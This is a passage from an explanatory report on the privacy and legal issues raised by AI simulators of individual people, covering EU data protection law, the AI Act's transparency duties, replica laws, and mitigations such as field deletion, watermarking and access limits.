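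Not every entry is this sensitive. "Disagrees with closing the library on Saturdays" is arguably just a complaint about a service, while "believes the state should own all housing" is plainly political. The belief, value and stance fields carry the most legal risk, though an emotion entry such as "despair about her illness" also reveals health information.

The exception for information that people have made public is narrower than it sounds. In 2024, the court ruled that a man's public statement about his sexual orientation didn't entitle Meta to use data about his orientation gathered elsewhere for personalised advertising. By analogy, if Dana once wrote which party she votes for, a developer could probably rely on that comment but would have a weaker case for inferring her religion from fifty other comments.

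The GDPR also gives Dana the right to see and correct her data and to object to its use. An organisation that got the data from another source normally has to tell her. But it can skip this if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, especially for research, so she may never learn that the record exists. The regulation doesn't cover purely personal activities, such as a former partner simulating her at home, and it doesn't protect the dead.

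The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends EU law to let developers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. A developer might use this to check whether a simulator misrepresents members of a religious minority, but the regulation doesn't give developers general permission to infer people's religion.

### The duty to disclose AI

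The EU's AI Act adds four transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies with generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service, from deployers, who use it professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out the duties. The last column of the table shows how they apply to a written simulation of Dana.

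| Duty | Who has it | Does it cover a written simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI | Provider | Yes, if the simulator talks to someone and this isn't already obvious |
| Mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Provider | Yes, in general |
| Tell people when a system is recognising their emotions | Deployer | No, because the definition covers only biometric data, such as faces and voices |
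| Disclose deep fakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Only the part about text, and only if someone publishes it for that purpose |

The Act defines a deep fake as image, audio or video content. A realistic video of Dana reading a simulated comment would therefore need a label. The same comment posted as text under her name might not need one, although readers could be just as wrong about who wrote it.

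The duty for text also doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. If the council publishes a report on library hours that includes simulated replies, an official has reviewed it, and the council takes editorial responsibility for it, the council may not have to disclose that AI wrote the replies. It could then falsely attribute them without breaching this duty.

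The duties also don't apply to some of the people most likely to cause harm. Individuals acting in a purely personal capacity don't count as deployers, and neither do platforms that only pass on what others make. The Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, an exemption that may cover many simulators until someone offers them as a product. Its stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, don't apply until 2 December 2027.

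The European Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Companies can also follow a code of practice on AI-generated content. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance.

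### Do replica laws protect how someone writes?

Laws on digital replicas mostly protect how people look and sound. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 covers a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness. A California law from the same year limits what performers can sign away in contracts and defines a digital replica as a highly realistic electronic representation of someone's "voice or visual likeness". Neither law protects opinions or a way of writing. Copyright protects the sentences Dana wrote but not her habit of ending with a pointed question.

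The newest EU prohibition has the same limit. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems for making realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Companies that offer systems intended for such material must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. No comparable rule requires proof of consent before someone builds a text simulator of Dana.

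Older laws are more useful against written impersonation because they concern the deception itself. In California, it has been a crime since 2011 to credibly impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud somebody. Fraud and defamation laws can apply too. But these laws mostly help after the damage is done, and it may be unclear who is responsible. Wellyanto and colleagues ask who would be liable if a clone published something defamatory, and they consider clones made without permission an even more pressing concern.

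AI companies' terms of use also focus on deception. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited deceptively impersonating a living or dead person without explicit disclosure. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Companies revise these policies often, but under wording like this, posting a fake comment as Dana would be a violation. Privately predicting what she would write probably wouldn't be, unless another rule on privacy or profiling applied.

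Developers of simulators also set their own terms of use. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for how well models imitate individuals, prohibits using its materials to profile people or make harmful decisions about them. Its developers plan to release the code under a research licence. Such terms give honest users a clear rule and may give the developers grounds to act against people who break it, but the developers can't see what someone does with a downloaded copy.

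### Leaving out sensitive fields

A developer can also reduce the risk by changing what the record contains. The simplest change is to delete the sensitive fields, and the dropout experiment gives a rough idea of the cost. With a single field, the version of HumanLM that Choi trained on incomplete profiles kept about 88% of its full-profile score. Ordinary HumanLM lost more. Dropout improved single-field scores by 23% on average and full-profile scores by 15%, so ordinary HumanLM kept about

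0.88 × 1.15 / 1.23 = 0.82

or 82% of its score with one field. Deleting four of the five fields would therefore reduce fidelity by roughly 18%, and training the model to expect gaps would make up for the loss. One reason Choi gives for the method is that people restrict their personal information for privacy reasons. From Dana's point of view, the method partly defeats that choice.

So deletion does little to stop someone from simulating her. It may still keep her politics or religion out of a file that others can search, provided that the remaining fields don't give them away. A developer could test this by asking a model to guess the deleted entry from the rest of the profile:

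leakage = (accuracy with the remaining profile − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If a model guesses people's party correctly 80% of the time from profiles with the party field deleted, and 50% of the time without the profiles, the leakage is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. This means 60% of what the deletion should have hidden is still there. Supporting quotations in the other fields are a likely cause, so a developer who deletes a field should check them too.

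These figures concern the profile. Nobody has measured how much worse HumanLM would perform without the stance or belief field in its states. Removing stance would probably hurt most on posts where people take sides, but the model could still work out a stance in its reasoning trace.

### Coarser entries

Simulators can predict survey answers almost as well when detailed entries are replaced with vaguer ones. In Park and colleagues' study, neither summarising the interviews nor removing most of each transcript lowered accuracy by much. The loss of accuracy is probably greater for written replies, since Naous and colleagues' simulator got worse at predicting users' words when its states contained only a rating.

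Vaguer entries aren't always safer. "Left-wing" is vaguer than "wants the library open on Saturdays" but much more sensitive. HumanLM's belief field accepts only general assumptions, which makes sensitive entries more likely. Recording a narrow opinion about the matter at hand, without the general principle behind it, would often be better for privacy.

### Letting the person correct the record

If Dana could read her record, she could remove the invented shift pattern and the belief about planners that she never held. Such corrections should usually improve fidelity. Pohl and colleagues' simulators did much better with people's real starting opinions than with inferred ones. But some people would change true entries that embarrass them, and the simulator would then describe the person they would like to be. The short self-descriptions in Park and colleagues' study did no better than demographics,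 so asking people to correct specific entries is probably more useful than asking them to describe themselves from scratch.

Letting people correct their records has two privacy drawbacks. The developer has to know who Dana is to show her the record, which conflicts with de-identification. A corrected record is also more useful to anyone who steals it or wants to manipulate her. It therefore makes sense to let people delete the whole record as well as correct it.

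### Marking guesses as guesses

HumanLM's profiles use the same format for demographics people have stated and for Claude's interpretation of their values. Each entry could record its source and date, for example "inferred from two comments, March 2026" or "stated by Dana". An official who read "distrusts the council (inferred from one comment)" would have less excuse for quoting it as Dana's opinion.

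Marking entries as uncertain does not reduce the simulation's fidelity if a developer keeps the marks in the stored record and leaves them out of the prompt. However, the simulator would then treat guesses and facts alike. The effect of including the marks in the prompt is harder to predict. Ideally, the model would give less weight to uncertain entries, but Ren and colleagues found that telling a model that someone has no particular preference can change its choices in unintended ways.

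### Labelling simulated replies

Zhou and colleagues ask users of their simulators to label the output as synthetic and not to treat it as evidence from real people. A label next to the reply doesn't change the reply, so it doesn't make the simulation less faithful. It can affect how others respond, though, since a trainee who knows that a patient is simulated may take the conversation less seriously. The main weakness of a visible label is that someone can copy the text without it.

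A mark in the wording itself can survive copying, but short replies leave little room for one. In one common method, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model favours one of them. Ordinary writing uses the favoured half about 50% of the time. Suppose that marked text uses it 72% of the time:

- In a 25-word reply, 18 words come from the favoured half. Unmarked text has 18 or more about 2% of the time by chance.
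- In a 250-word text, 180 words do. This practically never happens by chance.

A forum that checked 10,000 genuine comments of 25 words each would wrongly flag about 200 of them. A stronger mark would cause fewer errors but make the simulator's wording less like Dana's. Rewriting a few words could hide the mark in a short comment.

Detectors of AI writing that don't rely on a mark have similar trouble. The detector Pangram has limitations on short texts, so Gul and colleagues joined a user's messages until they passed 100 words before using it. The simulator they released still fooled at least one of their three detectors in most conversations.

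### Restricting access

Keeping a simulator private doesn't reduce its fidelity for authorised users, but it makes the developer's claims harder to check. Gul and colleagues, for example, could test only one version of HumanLM. A compromise is to let outside researchers send questions to a simulator on the developer's servers, where the developer can record requests and block suspicious ones. Someone with Dana's old comments could still give them to a general model.

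Access to the source text therefore matters at least as much as access to the simulator. Wellyanto and colleagues removed identifying details, let the model look up messages without training on them, and destroyed the data when the study ended. Deleting a stored message is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model. Skipping the training probably makes the imitation less convincing, since the best impersonators in Shi and colleagues' study were trained on people's messages. That may be acceptable for rehearsing a difficult conversation or testing a council announcement, because neither use requires a reply that could fool Dana's sister.
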